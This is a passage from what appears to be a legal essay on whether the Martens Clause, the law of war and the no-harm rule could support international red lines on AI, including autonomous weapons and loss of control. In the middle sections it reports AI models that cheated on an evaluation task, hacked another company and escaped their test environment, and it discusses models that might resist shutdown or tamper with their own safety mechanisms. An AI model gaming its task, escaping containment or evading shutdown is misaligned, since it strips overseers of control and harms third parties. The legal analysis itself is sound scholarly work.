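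The Court then turned to the general rules of humanitarian law and found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with them. Britain, however, had described a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas that would harm few civilians. The Court complained that no state had specified when such a strike would be justified or shown that it would not escalate, but said it could not be certain that every use would be unlawful. It also took into account each state's right to survival. By seven votes to seven, with the president's casting vote, it held that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful but that it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence. Three of the seven judges who voted against this, including Shahabuddeen, had also rejected the finding that no complete ban existed.

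If the clause could not complete a ban on nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to do so for autonomous weapons. Britain's warship example was disputed for nuclear weapons, but an autonomous weapon can attack a warship far from any civilian. The diplomatic record is also weaker. In its nuclear resolutions, the Assembly called the use of the weapons a direct violation of the UN Charter, while its 2024 resolution on military AI, which Staiano discusses, calls for safeguards that include human judgement and control. It does help the campaigners that autonomous weapons have no history comparable to half a century of nuclear deterrence.

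### The argument of *Heed the Call*

Human Rights Watch, a campaign group that helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote *Heed the Call* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Its argument has four parts:

1. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the Martens Clause applies to them.
2. The principles of humanity require compassion, judgement and respect for human dignity, and machines are incapable of these.
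3. The public, experts and governments object to machines deciding to kill, so the weapons also offend public conscience.
4. States should therefore ban the development, production and use of the weapons.

Human Rights Watch concludes by demanding new law. It writes that the weapons would contravene the clause, but it does not commit itself to one reading and claims only that the clause, at a minimum, gives states factors to consider. It also calls for a treaty in its later work. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, argued that a treaty requiring meaningful human control would in effect prohibit weapons that lack it. *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) described the final text of the CCW's expert group as a sufficient basis for negotiating new law.

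The clause has worked before as an argument for a treaty. When experts discussed blinding lasers in 1991, an ICRC lawyer recommended that states weigh the clause's criteria in deciding whether to restrict the weapons. Critics later described the lasers as inhumane and abhorrent, and the CCW's members banned them in 1995. When the European Parliament urged states to ratify the ban, it used the clause's own words to condemn deliberate blinding. But governments still negotiated a protocol rather than announcing that the clause had already outlawed the lasers.

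The second premise, about humanity, combines a claim about performance with a claim about dignity. The performance claim is that machines lack the judgement and the reluctance to kill that help soldiers spare lives. Better machines would weaken this claim, and Human Rights Watch also admits that machines would be free of the anger and fear that lead soldiers to commit atrocities.

The dignity objection to autonomous weapons would still apply if the technology improved. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether machines should hold the power of life and death even if they could choose targets properly. Human Rights Watch answers that a killing respects dignity only if the killer understands the value of the life taken.

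Existing law doesn't require human soldiers to reflect on the worth of each person they attack. An artillery crew may fire on enemy troops it never sees. Ticehurst thinks the principles of humanity add little to the law because they largely repeat the existing rule against using more force than a military objective requires. Human Rights Watch could reply that somebody decided to shell those troops in that place and could have decided otherwise. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a single trench has decided almost as much as the artillery crew, while one who sends it to search a province for a week has decided much less.

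### The Holy See's version

The Holy See, which conducts the Catholic Church's diplomacy, objects to autonomous weapons even when they work perfectly. Mauri, who served in its delegation, imagines a weapon that kills a lawful target, complies with every rule and leaves no doubt about who is accountable. The Holy See would still condemn the killing because no human decided to kill.

The Holy See told the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in 2014, that decisions over life and death need compassion and insight, which are "neither replaceable nor programmable". In 2015 it added that a human can depart from the letter of a rule to protect its spirit. It first alluded to the Martens Clause in April 2018 and named it that August, calling it a compass for the talks. These arguments rest on the religious belief that an enemy is a person made in God's image.

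Mauri makes a legal argument that doesn't depend on the theology. In it, humanity is a permanent foundation of humanitarian law, but its content develops with history. Nobody wrote down a requirement for human control over killing because people took that control for granted. Now that machines could remove it, the principle of humanity requires human deliberation whenever someone uses lethal force against a person. On this reading, autonomous weapons that target people are already unlawful. A treaty would still be useful, because states are more likely to obey a clear written ban.

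One difficulty is deciding which of an age's moral convictions should become law. In 1139 a Church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians. Mauri attributes the ban to a chivalric society's horror at a weapon that let peasants shoot down knights. That moral conviction was sincere, but it mostly protected the upper class.

Limiting the argument to human targets is also hard to defend. Mauri accepts that it does not easily extend to weapons that attack military objects, but a tank usually has a crew. If being killed because of a sensor reading violates a soldier's dignity, it is not obvious why being inside a tank makes a difference. An advocate could reply that the machine selects the vehicle and not the people, but the crew still die without human deliberation.

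### Who speaks for public conscience

Human Rights Watch looks for public conscience in the views of the public, experts and governments. It cites four surveys:

| Year | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Americans | 55% opposed the trend towards using autonomous weapons |
| 2015 | More than 1,000 people from 54 countries | 56% opposed developing and using them |
| 2017 | 11,500 people from 25 countries | 56% opposed using them |
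| 2018 | About 1,000 Belgians | 60% wanted Belgium to support a ban, and 23% disagreed |

These majorities are not large. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the wording of a question can influence the answer and that people may answer without moral reflection. In the 2015 survey, only 34 per cent of respondents rejected the weapons because they believed humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Other opponents worried about reliability, proliferation or accountability. The fear that a weapon might malfunction is a good reason to test it, but it is not necessarily a dictate of conscience.

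For this reason, Human Rights Watch gives more weight to experts, including the more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers who had signed an open letter against the weapons by June 2018. Their views are better informed, but they may not represent the field, because signatories of open letters select themselves and there is no count of the experts who decline to sign.

Nauru went further before the ICJ and proposed that judges consult declarations by qualified people with no government role. Shahabuddeen preferred authoritative sources, especially General Assembly resolutions. The British lawyer Christopher Greenwood thought public conscience "too vague a concept" to support a separate rule of law. Ticehurst replies that powerful military states can block both treaties and customary law, and that the clause gives everyone else a say. That is a reason to want the bold reading, but it doesn't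 show that states agreed to it. Shahabuddeen's approach is the most workable, but it would allow a majority in the Assembly to bind states that had voted against a resolution, which the Assembly normally cannot do.

Many governments support a legally binding instrument, but their number does not seem to have grown. *Heed the Call* reported that more than 100 states wanted one in 2018, including members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had made a joint statement. The latest count is in the title of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* (2026). The two counts may have used different methods, so they do not prove a decline.

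### "Cases not covered"

The clause applies only where other agreements do not, and some lawyers say that it therefore does not apply to autonomous weapons. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, for example, argue that humanitarian law already deals with the issues the weapons raise, so there is no gap for the clause to fill. Human Rights Watch replies that existing law covers the weapons only in general terms.

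It would be better to decide whether the Martens Clause applies to a new weapon by asking whether existing rules address the particular objection to it. If general rules were enough to exclude the clause, it could never apply to a new weapon, because those rules apply to every weapon. Requiring a specific treaty to exclude it would bring every new invention under the clause as soon as it was built. The existing rules deal at length with harm to civilians but do not address whether a person must decide on the killing of a combatant, so the objection based on dignity has the best claim to be a case not covered.

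This creates some tension in the wider campaign, because the more successfully its lawyers argue that the ordinary rules already require human judgement, the less they can rely on the Martens Clause.

### The governments that oppose a ban

The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon", though it accepted that humanity and public conscience are relevant to discussing the ethics of automation in warfare. Russia had once called the clause redundant, but at the same meeting it described the clause as an integral part of customary law. Russia still opposes a treaty on autonomous weapons, so accepting the clause appears to commit a government to very little.

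Supporters of a ban reply that the American view makes most of the clause pointless. If the clause only preserves custom, its words about humanity and public conscience add nothing, and lawyers normally try to give every term in a treaty a meaning. This is a strong argument against the American view. But the words would also have a meaning if they guided interpretation, so the argument doesn't prove that they can ban a weapon. Influential states have rejected that stronger reading for decades, so a court would need unusually clear evidence to adopt it.

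### Loss of control

The Martens Clause protects "civilians and combatants", categories that belong to armed conflict, so it would not apply if a company lost control of a model in peacetime. Several disarmament treaties that operate in peacetime, including the Biological Weapons Convention, refer to the clause in their preambles, but a preamble creates no binding rule, and those treaties concern weapons.

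The Martens Clause still gives campaigners a fair argument by analogy for adopting a similar clause in an AI treaty, but it does not show that one already exists. States adopted the clause because they knew that no code of war would ever be complete. Campaigners could argue that rules on AI are incomplete too, so humanity and public conscience should fill the gaps there as well. But outside the law of war, the usual starting point is that a state may do what no rule forbids. The Martens Clause qualifies that freedom because states accepted it in treaties about war, and they have not accepted an equivalent for AI.

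The ICJ has recognised a related idea that does apply in peacetime. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, it relied on "elementary considerations of humanity" in holding Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about a minefield in its waters. A lawyer might argue that a government must likewise warn others if it knows of an uncontrolled AI system, but that duty would be much narrower than a ban on creating one.

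Mauri's argument about unstated assumptions is perhaps the easiest to transfer to AI red lines. People have always assumed that humans control their machines, just as they assumed that humans decide whom to kill in war. The Public Voice's termination rule is based on the same assumption of control. But people also once assumed that a human would drive every car, and driverless cars did not become unlawful when that assumption failed. The argument needs a moral reason why humans must keep control over AI. Human Rights Watch's account of dignity provides only part of that reason, because it concerns the decision to kill a particular person, and a system that escaped human control might kill nobody or might cause deaths without selecting anyone.

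Public alarm about AI would be weak evidence of such a rule. People may fear an uncontrollable system as they fear an earthquake, without believing that anyone has done wrong. To count as conscience as *Heed the Call* uses the term, the alarm would have to express a moral judgement about conduct, such as the view that no company may knowingly build a system it cannot stop. Even a widely shared judgement of that kind would not be enough by itself, since decades of condemnation in the General Assembly did not establish a customary ban on using nuclear weapons.

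Statements by governments are stronger evidence. The declaration of September 2026, in which leaders from twenty countries wrote that AI must remain under human control, is better evidence than any poll, though these countries are a small minority of the world's states. Repeated General Assembly resolutions declaring it unlawful to build uncontrollable AI, with the United States and China voting in favour, would be better still.

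The argument for a ban is in one respect stronger for loss of control than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers openly claimed a right to use their weapons, whereas governments do not generally claim a right to build AI that nobody can control. But restraint creates customary law only if states believe that the law requires it. In 1996 states disagreed about whether fifty years without nuclear war reflected a legal duty or just the lack of an occasion to use the weapons, and the ICJ declined to infer a duty. Governments have an even simpler non-legal reason to avoid uncontrollable AI, because it would endanger them too.

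## Why the law of war does not reach loss of control

Like the Martens Clause, most humanitarian rules on weapons apply only during an armed conflict. Most also apply only when a party to the conflict carries out an attack using a weapon or some other means or method of warfare. An AI system that escapes its developer in peacetime will usually meet none of these conditions, however much damage it does.

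### What the rules require

The Geneva Conventions deliberately leave "armed conflict" undefined. The drafters wanted its existence to depend on the facts, because under older law a government could deny that it was at war. According to the ICRC's *How Is the Term "Armed Conflict" Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), an international armed conflict exists when one state resorts to armed force against another, however briefly. Askary and Hosseinnejad (2026) call this "first shot" reading dominant, though they argue against applying it to a targeted killing on a third state's territory. The International Law Association (2010) concluded instead that even between states the violence must be organised and intense.

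Everyone agrees that a first shot is not enough to start an armed conflict within a state. Government forces must be fighting an organised armed group, or such groups must be fighting each other, and the violence must go beyond riots and sporadic attacks. A group counts as organised if it has a command structure and can sustain military operations, according to the book chapter *International and Non-International Armed Conflicts*.

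A large swarm of escaped AI agents would fit poorly as a party to a conflict, though it might coordinate better than many militias do. Humanitarian law places its duties on people and on the states and groups they form, and a swarm with no human members has nobody to bear them.

The requirement of an attack excludes more cases of loss of control than the requirement of a weapon, means or method of warfare. Software can count as a weapon, means or method of warfare if an army fights with it. But Additional Protocol I defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, and an accident is not directed against one.

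Some humanitarian rules also apply in peacetime. States must respect the Geneva Conventions "in all circumstances", and some duties to clear leftover weapons begin only when the fighting ends. The ICRC also counts the treaties against stockpiling mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons as part of humanitarian law. For AI, the most important peacetime rule is Article 36, which requires states to review new weapons.

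All these exceptions concern war or weapons. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI has the same limit. As Khachatryan reports, it affirms that humanitarian law applies "throughout all stages of the life-cycle" of AI, but only "in the military domain".

Three hard cases show how far the conditions reach:

| | A military system disobeys in wartime | A state's cyber agent spreads in peacetime | A company's model leaves its test environment |
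|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Yes | Depends on the effects, and perhaps on intent | No |
| Party to it | Yes | Yes, if there is a conflict | No |
| Weapon, means or method | Yes | Likely for sabotage, doubtful for spying | No |
| Attack | Yes, at launch | Doubtful if the spread is accidental | No |
| Main rules that apply | Rules on attacks and weapons | Peacetime law, and possibly weapons review | National law |

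### A weapon that stops obeying

Suppose an army launches twenty armed drones against a column of enemy tanks. Two hours later, the drones ignore an order to return and fly on towards a town. Humanitarian law applies in full, but it mainly governs the launch. On the ICRC's reading, the commander had to allow for malfunction, hacking and enemy deception when deciding to launch. If the commander could not limit the drones' effects in time and space, launching them was an indiscriminate attack.

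Once the drones have gone astray, the army must do everything feasible to call off unlawful strikes. This duty achieves little if the drones no longer respond to commands, so the ICRC wants autonomous weapons to destroy or neutralise themselves if their users cannot deactivate them, and to have a backup mechanism in case that fails.

A 1907 Hague convention forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless when they break loose, and torpedoes when they miss. This is probably the closest that humanitarian law comes to a red line on loss of control, because it requires weapons to be designed for the possibility that control will fail. But the convention governs only naval weapons, and it applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it.

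An army can lose control of its weapons without breaking the rules on attacks. This would happen if the commander had good reason to expect lawful results, and the drones did not respond to the recall but destroyed only the tanks, far from any civilian.

If the drones hit the town instead, a commander who took reasonable care has probably committed no war crime, but the state may still be responsible. The legal scholar Magdalena Pacholska argues that military AI may complicate individual responsibility but raises no unique issues for state responsibility. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* adds that a state may also be responsible for failures in developing or acquiring the system. The state could plead that the event was beyond its control, but international law does not allow that excuse if the state caused the situation or assumed the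 risk of it. Sending out armed machines that might stop obeying commands seems very close to assuming that risk.

### A cyber agent that spreads

Suppose an intelligence agency releases an AI agent, in peacetime, into the network of a rival's missile factory. The agent copies itself to the factory's suppliers, and within a week hospitals in a third country cannot open their patient records. The agency is part of a state, so its acts count as the state's. It is much less clear whether those acts have started an armed conflict.

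According to the ICRC, experts generally agree that cyber operations with physical effects similar to those of conventional weapons would start an international armed conflict. The law is not settled for operations that only disrupt or disable digital infrastructure, as in the case of the locked hospital records.

It may also matter that nobody intended the spread. In 2016 the ICRC wrote that a mistake, or an individual's unauthorised act, does not amount to armed conflict if the state does not endorse it. *International and Non-International Armed Conflicts* rejects this view for three reasons:

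- Past wars may themselves have begun through mistakes or unauthorised acts.
- When a state's regular forces have acted, it is unclear whose endorsement would count.
- It is contradictory to hold a state responsible for an unauthorised act but ignore the same act when deciding whether a conflict exists.

The chapter is mainly about nuclear weapons, and its example is a submarine that launches a nuclear attack after its government has officially renounced the use of force. The objections are convincing in that case, because the victims would need the law's protection whatever the government had intended. They are weaker for a stray cyber agent. The supposed contradiction is not real, because a state can owe compensation for an accident without the accident putting two countries at war.

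Calling the accident an armed conflict would also have a drawback, because humanitarian law gives permissions as well as protections. According to the International Law Association, these permissions include killing without warning, detaining without trial and seizing cargo on the high seas. The country with the locked hospital records would gain little from these rights against a government that had made a mistake, and its people might be in greater danger.

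Without an armed conflict, the injured state has to rely on peacetime law, such as the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. If the agency's government had joined Additional Protocol I and meant the agent as a means of warfare, humanitarian law would have required it to review the agent before adopting it. That duty probably does not cover a tool built only for spying.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, is a partial precedent. By 2010 it had spread to many thousands of other computers, but the damage stayed narrow because its programmers had written it to sabotage only equipment set up like the plant's. An AI agent that chooses its own next step may have no such limit, which makes its effects harder to foresee in any review.

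### A company's model that escapes

A case of this kind occurred in July 2026. OpenAI announced that its models had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". By OpenAI's account, which Lawfare summarises, the models were trying to cheat on the task OpenAI had set them, not to attack anyone.

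None of the four conditions held. No state had used force, OpenAI was not acting for a party to a conflict, nobody had used the models as a means of warfare, and there was no adversary. Greater damage would not have changed this. If the models had shut down a power grid and people had died, a private company not acting for a state would still not have started an international armed conflict. Nor would there have been a non-international one, because OpenAI is not an armed group.

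US law did apply to the intrusion, which Hugging Face reported to law enforcement. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, said that the incident raised questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act but that it was too early to say whether anyone had broken the law.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges OpenAI's officials admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company withheld details of those incidents. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

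California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, so it has to present a loss of control as an unfair business practice or a nuisance instead of citing a rule that developers must keep control of their models. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court could count them differently. California also wants an order to stop the unlawful practices, which might matter more to OpenAI than the money.

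The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in September that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Türk wants the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines, so he is arguing for new law. The Next Web also notes that the European Union's AI Act already contains binding prohibitions, but these cover uses such as social scoring, not a system's capabilities.

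### Rules for fighting and rules against accidents

Widening the definition of armed conflict to include loss of control would not solve the problem, because humanitarian law was written for war. It accepts that armies will kill people and aims to limit the killing. The proportionality rule, for example, allows an attack that is expected to kill civilians as long as the deaths would not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

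If a company applied the proportionality rule to testing a model with a one in a thousand chance of escaping and disabling a hospital, it would have no military advantage to weigh against the expected harm. If it therefore counted no benefit at all, any expected harm would be excessive, and the rule would forbid almost all risky research. If it instead counted the value of a better model, it would be using a test that states have never agreed to, and it could justify a great deal of risk.

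The rules on attacks also assume that someone has decided to use violence. A lawyer examining an air strike can ask who chose the target and what that person knew. After a laboratory accident, the important decisions are how well to isolate the test, how many people to assign to watch it, and whether to continue after a warning. The duty to take precautions comes closest to covering such decisions because it requires care, not a guaranteed result, but it applies to people who conduct military operations.

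"Loss of human control" means different things in the two debates. When the ICRC warns about it, the main concern is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose exactly whom it strikes or when, even if the weapon works as designed. The proposed AI red line concerns systems that people cannot reliably correct or stop. A ship's missile defence can fire without human approval and still be switched off on command, while a model with no weapon could evade its developer's control. The ICRC's warning is therefore weak support for a ban on uncontrollable AI.

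### The proposal in *The LLM Mirage*

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, want to extend part of humanitarian law's approach to AI systems generally. They argue that the US government has wrongly judged a model's danger by the computing power used to build it. President Biden's executive order on AI, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Such a threshold would miss models in use by the Ukrainian military that are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

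They would instead define AI weaponisation by intent and capability. A system would count as weaponised if someone deliberately used it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, or if it had an "objective immediate capability" to cause such harm, whatever its developer intended. The definition would also cover systems that give one side an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or that materially reduce the skill, time or resources needed to do harm. It would include a model that could design a workable way to make a nerve agent, but not a crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining before it could find military targets.

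The legal model for the proposed tests is the Article 36 review, which covers a weapon's foreseeable use and effects as well as its physical form. Evaluators would test what AI systems can do. For chemical weapons, they would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a way to make one, not whether it can describe a nerve agent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would oversee the tests in a secure facility disconnected from outside networks. The government would then adjust its export controls based on the results.

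The proposal would improve on existing weapons reviews by covering civilian systems that no army has adopted and by using evaluators independent of the developers, whereas governments review their own weapons. It would also work well for uplift, because it measures how much a system helps someone make a weapon. It might even have covered the models in the July incident, since Gupta and Reddie count advanced hacking ability as weaponisation whatever the developer's intent.

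As an account of existing law, however, the proposal goes too far. Article 36 covers only weapons, means and methods of warfare, and a company's commercial model is none of these until an army adopts it. Gupta and Reddie write, in discussing humanitarian law, that a model can become a weapon through "intentional development, modification, or deployment" for military effects, but their own definition does not require intention once the capability exists. Dropping that requirement may be sensible policy, but humanitarian law provides no authority for it. A bulldozer can demolish an occupied house, but nobody has to review it as a weapon before a builder buys it. Humanitarian law also permits armies to seek asymmetric advantage, as they do in every war.

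The proposal also does little about loss of control, because its tests measure what a system could do for someone who wants to cause harm, not whether it will stop when told to. Some of the abilities tested do matter for loss of control, since a model needs some hacking skill to escape from a well-guarded computer. But a model with modest skills that resisted shutdown could pass the tests, while a highly skilled one that always stopped on command would fail.

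A review based on intended use is especially unsuitable for loss of control, which is a departure from intended use. Foreseeable effects are a better standard, and more effects become foreseeable with experience. California already alleges that OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion. Whatever the court decides, developers can no longer plausibly call an escape during testing unimaginable.

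Testing is itself also dangerous. OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, so a rule requiring review before release would not have prevented the accident. The isolated facility that Gupta and Reddie propose would reduce the risk during official tests, but not earlier, when a developer trains a model and tries it out on its own computers.

### What carries over to AI

The idea that people must keep control is useful for an AI treaty, but it needs adapting. In the CCW expert group's draft, human control is a means of complying with the rules on attacks. Civilian AI has no equivalent set of rules, so a treaty would have to make human control a duty in its own right.

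The mines convention of 1907 offers better wording than the draft because it specifies what must happen when control fails. A similar clause could require an AI system to shut down once its operators can no longer direct it, which is close to the red-lines campaign's termination principle. Because an AI system, unlike a mine, might tamper with its own safety mechanism, drafters would have to require evidence that the shutdown works even when the system behaves in ways its developer did not expect.

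Article 36 weapons review is a useful guide to timing, because it starts during development and resumes after important modifications. A treaty could likewise require developers to assess an AI model before internal testing begins and again after retraining that changes what it can do. The treaty should also let an outside body check the results, which Article 36 does not provide for.

Neither idea amounts to an existing ban on developing uncontrollable AI. Humanitarian law has no general ban on development even for autonomous weapons, and Article 36 presupposes that a state may start to develop a weapon before it knows whether using that weapon would be lawful.

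## The duty to prevent harm to other states

Under the no-harm rule, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause significant damage in other countries. The rule applies in peacetime and covers accidents. It is customary international law, so it binds the United States and China without either having to sign a new treaty. The rule developed from disputes over smoke, mines and paper mills, and no international court has yet applied it to an AI system.

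### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and timber across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only to serious cases in which "clear and convincing evidence" established the injury. The tribunal required the smelter to stop causing damage in Washington and held that Canada had to ensure that it did.

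The *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 concerned mines rather than pollution. Two British destroyers struck mines that Albania had failed to warn ships about, and many sailors died. The ICJ did not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them. It held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

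The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, developed the principle into nineteen articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad through their "physical consequences", and set out the precautions a government should take before allowing them. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles (Pemmaraju, 2023), but states have never turned them into a treaty. They are therefore not directly binding, though lawyers cite them as evidence of customary international law.

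In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on their shared river. The ICJ held that Uruguay had broken its treaty duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina. It found no proof that the one working mill had polluted the river unlawfully, and it refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it. The court also said that, under general international law, a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment, and that an environmental impact assessment is now required when a planned industrial activity may do serious harm across a border.

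The latest authority is the International Court of Justice's climate opinion of July 2025, which the General Assembly had requested. The court applied the rule to greenhouse gases. It rejected some states' argument that the rule covers only direct harm from one country to another, like the fumes from Trail, and not a worldwide problem to which everyone contributes. The opinion is not binding, but Simmons & Simmons' *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025) describes it as authoritative guidance on existing duties.

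The rule changed a great deal between 1941, when the Trail tribunal required clear evidence of injury, and 2025, when the climate opinion required states to act on "plausible indications of potential risks".

### What due diligence demands

Under the no-harm rule, a state must use the means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but it need not guarantee that none occurs. This standard is called due diligence. If a chemical plant explodes, the state has probably met the standard if it had good safety laws and inspected the plant regularly, but probably not if no inspector ever visited.

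In 1986 a fire at a warehouse of the Swiss company Sandoz sent toxic chemicals down the Rhine into Germany. The Swiss government had not started the fire or owned the warehouse, but it acknowledged responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately, according to the International Law Commission.

A government cannot easily excuse a failure to prevent harm by saying its own laws gave it no power to act. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which raided Union shipping for the Confederacy. Britain told the arbitrators in 1872 that it owed only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The United States argued for diligence "proportioned to the magnitude of the subject". The tribunal leaned towards the American definition and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's duty to amend inadequate laws.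 This precedent would make it harder for an American administration to excuse inaction by saying Congress had given it no power over AI laboratories.

How much care a state owes depends on the circumstances. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists six factors, including the vulnerability of the people at risk. The table shows how the other five apply to AI, and combines the likelihood of harm and the state's knowledge of it under foreseeability.

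| Factor | A state owes more care when | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The possible harm is graver | A model that could disable a power grid needs closer supervision than one that could leak a mailing list |
| Foreseeability | The harm is likelier, or people understand it better | A government owes more after a developer reports an escape than before |
| Capacity | The state has more money and expertise | The United States owes more than Nauru |
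| Control | The state has a firmer hold on the source | A government can inspect a laboratory at home but not a copy of its model running abroad |

Whether the duty applies depends on both the severity and the probability of the harm. The International Law Commission covers a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster, but not a very low probability of harm that is merely significant. For example, with invented numbers, a model with a one in two chance of disabling a foreign hospital's equipment for a day would probably be covered, as would one with a one in a thousand chance of blacking out a whole country. A model with a one in a million chance of disabling the hospital's equipment would not be covered.

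For climate change, the ICJ called the standard "stringent" and asked for a heightened degree of vigilance, mainly because science had "indisputably established" the risk and the risk threatened every state. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* (2025) concludes that only a state's utmost effort will now satisfy the duty. Its author was lead counsel for a conservation organisation in the proceedings, so this is partly an advocate's reading. The Court did use the word "utmost", but in discussing the national climate plans that the Paris Agreement requires.

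### The argument for AI

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, argue that due diligence already governs the design, development and deployment of AI. They rely on both the *Corfu Channel* principle and the no-harm rule. Applied to a company that builds a dangerous system, the argument runs as follows:

1. The developer is under a state's jurisdiction or control.
2. Its system creates a risk of significant harm in other states.
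3. The state knows about the risk or should know.
4. The state has reasonable means of reducing the risk.
5. The state must therefore use those means.

Jurisdiction is the easiest element to establish. A company with its staff and computers in California is under American jurisdiction. In the climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that states must regulate private operators as well as public ones, and that a state may be responsible for failing to limit the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction. The breach is the government's own failure to regulate, so a claimant need not show that the company acted for the state or that the government ordered or approved its actions. This is a large advantage over humanitarian law, which did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

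Some cases involve several states. If a British company trains its model in a Norwegian data centre, the Commission's articles would require both governments to comply, jointly where appropriate. If the model then copies itself to servers in Brazil, Brazil has a duty under *Corfu Channel* once it knows or should know about them. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run a copy anywhere and the original government loses most of its control, so it has to exercise its care before publication.

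### Harm outside the environment

If an escaped model shut down hospitals in France, people might die, but the environment would be unharmed. This is a problem for the argument because the ICJ's most demanding statements, including those on impact assessments and the stringent standard, all concern environmental harm.

The basic duty probably extends beyond environmental harm. The Commission defines harm as harm to "persons, property or the environment". In 2025 the ICJ cited the Corfu Channel case, in which explosions damaged ships and killed sailors, as one of the origins of the environmental duty. Coco and Dias add that early disputes concerned weapons, the treatment of foreigners and hostile propaganda. They also quote a Commission rapporteur who denied any intention to limit the subject to ecology.

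Governments are more divided over whether due diligence is an obligation. Coco and Dias report that Finland, France and the Netherlands have described it as one in their statements on digital technology. In a 2021 UN collection of national positions on cyberspace, the United States said it had not found the state practice needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law. If a general rule already existed by then, the objection came too late to release the United States from it. If the rule was still forming, the objection may matter a great deal, because so many leading AI developers are American.

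A lawyer could rely on *Corfu Channel* alone, but its principle is narrower than the no-harm rule. According to Coco and Dias, the *Corfu Channel* principle requires that the state knew, or had reason to know, of an act contrary to another state's rights, whereas a mere risk of harm can trigger the no-harm rule. Someone laid the mines off Albania deliberately, but it is less clear that a company's software violates France's rights when it gets into a French hospital's computers by accident.

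The most defensible position is that the duty of care covers deaths and physical damage from any source, but that applying its newer and stricter features outside environmental law still requires a separate argument.

### Physical consequences

The Commission limited its articles to harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences. It wanted to keep the subject manageable and to exclude, for example, the damage that one country's interest rates can do to another's economy. Under its commentary, the activity must have a physical quality and the harm must follow from that quality, not from "an intervening policy decision". The commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that someone will use the weapons in war.

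| Event | How the harm comes about | Do the 2001 articles cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An escaped model shuts down a foreign power grid | Software acts on machines without a human decision | Probably |
| An escaped model deletes a foreign company's records | The same, but only data is lost | Doubtful |
| A terrorist abroad follows a model's instructions for making a nerve agent | A person decides to use the instructions | Doubtful |
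| A model spreads false rumours that swing a foreign election | People believe the rumours and vote accordingly | No |

The articles seem to cover even the power grid example, though a sceptic could object that the harm does not come from the heat or noise of the developer's data centre. Computers control machinery through electrical signals, so the chain of causes is physical all the way from the laboratory to a hospital that loses power. If the articles cover a dam that bursts because its gates rusted, it would be strange for them to exclude one that bursts because software opened the gates.

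The weapons example implies that the Commission's articles support a red line on loss of control more strongly than one on uplift (helping people to make weapons of mass destruction), because an escape is an accident and misuse requires somebody's decision. This is unexpected, since campaigners can cite treaties against such help but none against loss of control. The *Alabama* arbitration is a better precedent for a red line on uplift, because it held Britain responsible for a ship's attacks although Confederate officers had chosen to make them. The analogy is imperfect, since the case concerned a neutral state's duties in wartime.

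Coco and Dias argue that the customary rule covers at least some non-physical harm. Their examples include anxiety about possible nuclear damage, the cost of relocating a population, and revenue lost when states settle a boundary. Such anxiety and relocation costs usually result from a physical hazard, so these examples do little to show that the rule covers deleted files. They also cite a 1936 convention that requires states to prevent broadcasts inciting war. This may weaken their argument, because states might not have needed a special treaty if a general rule had clearly covered propaganda.

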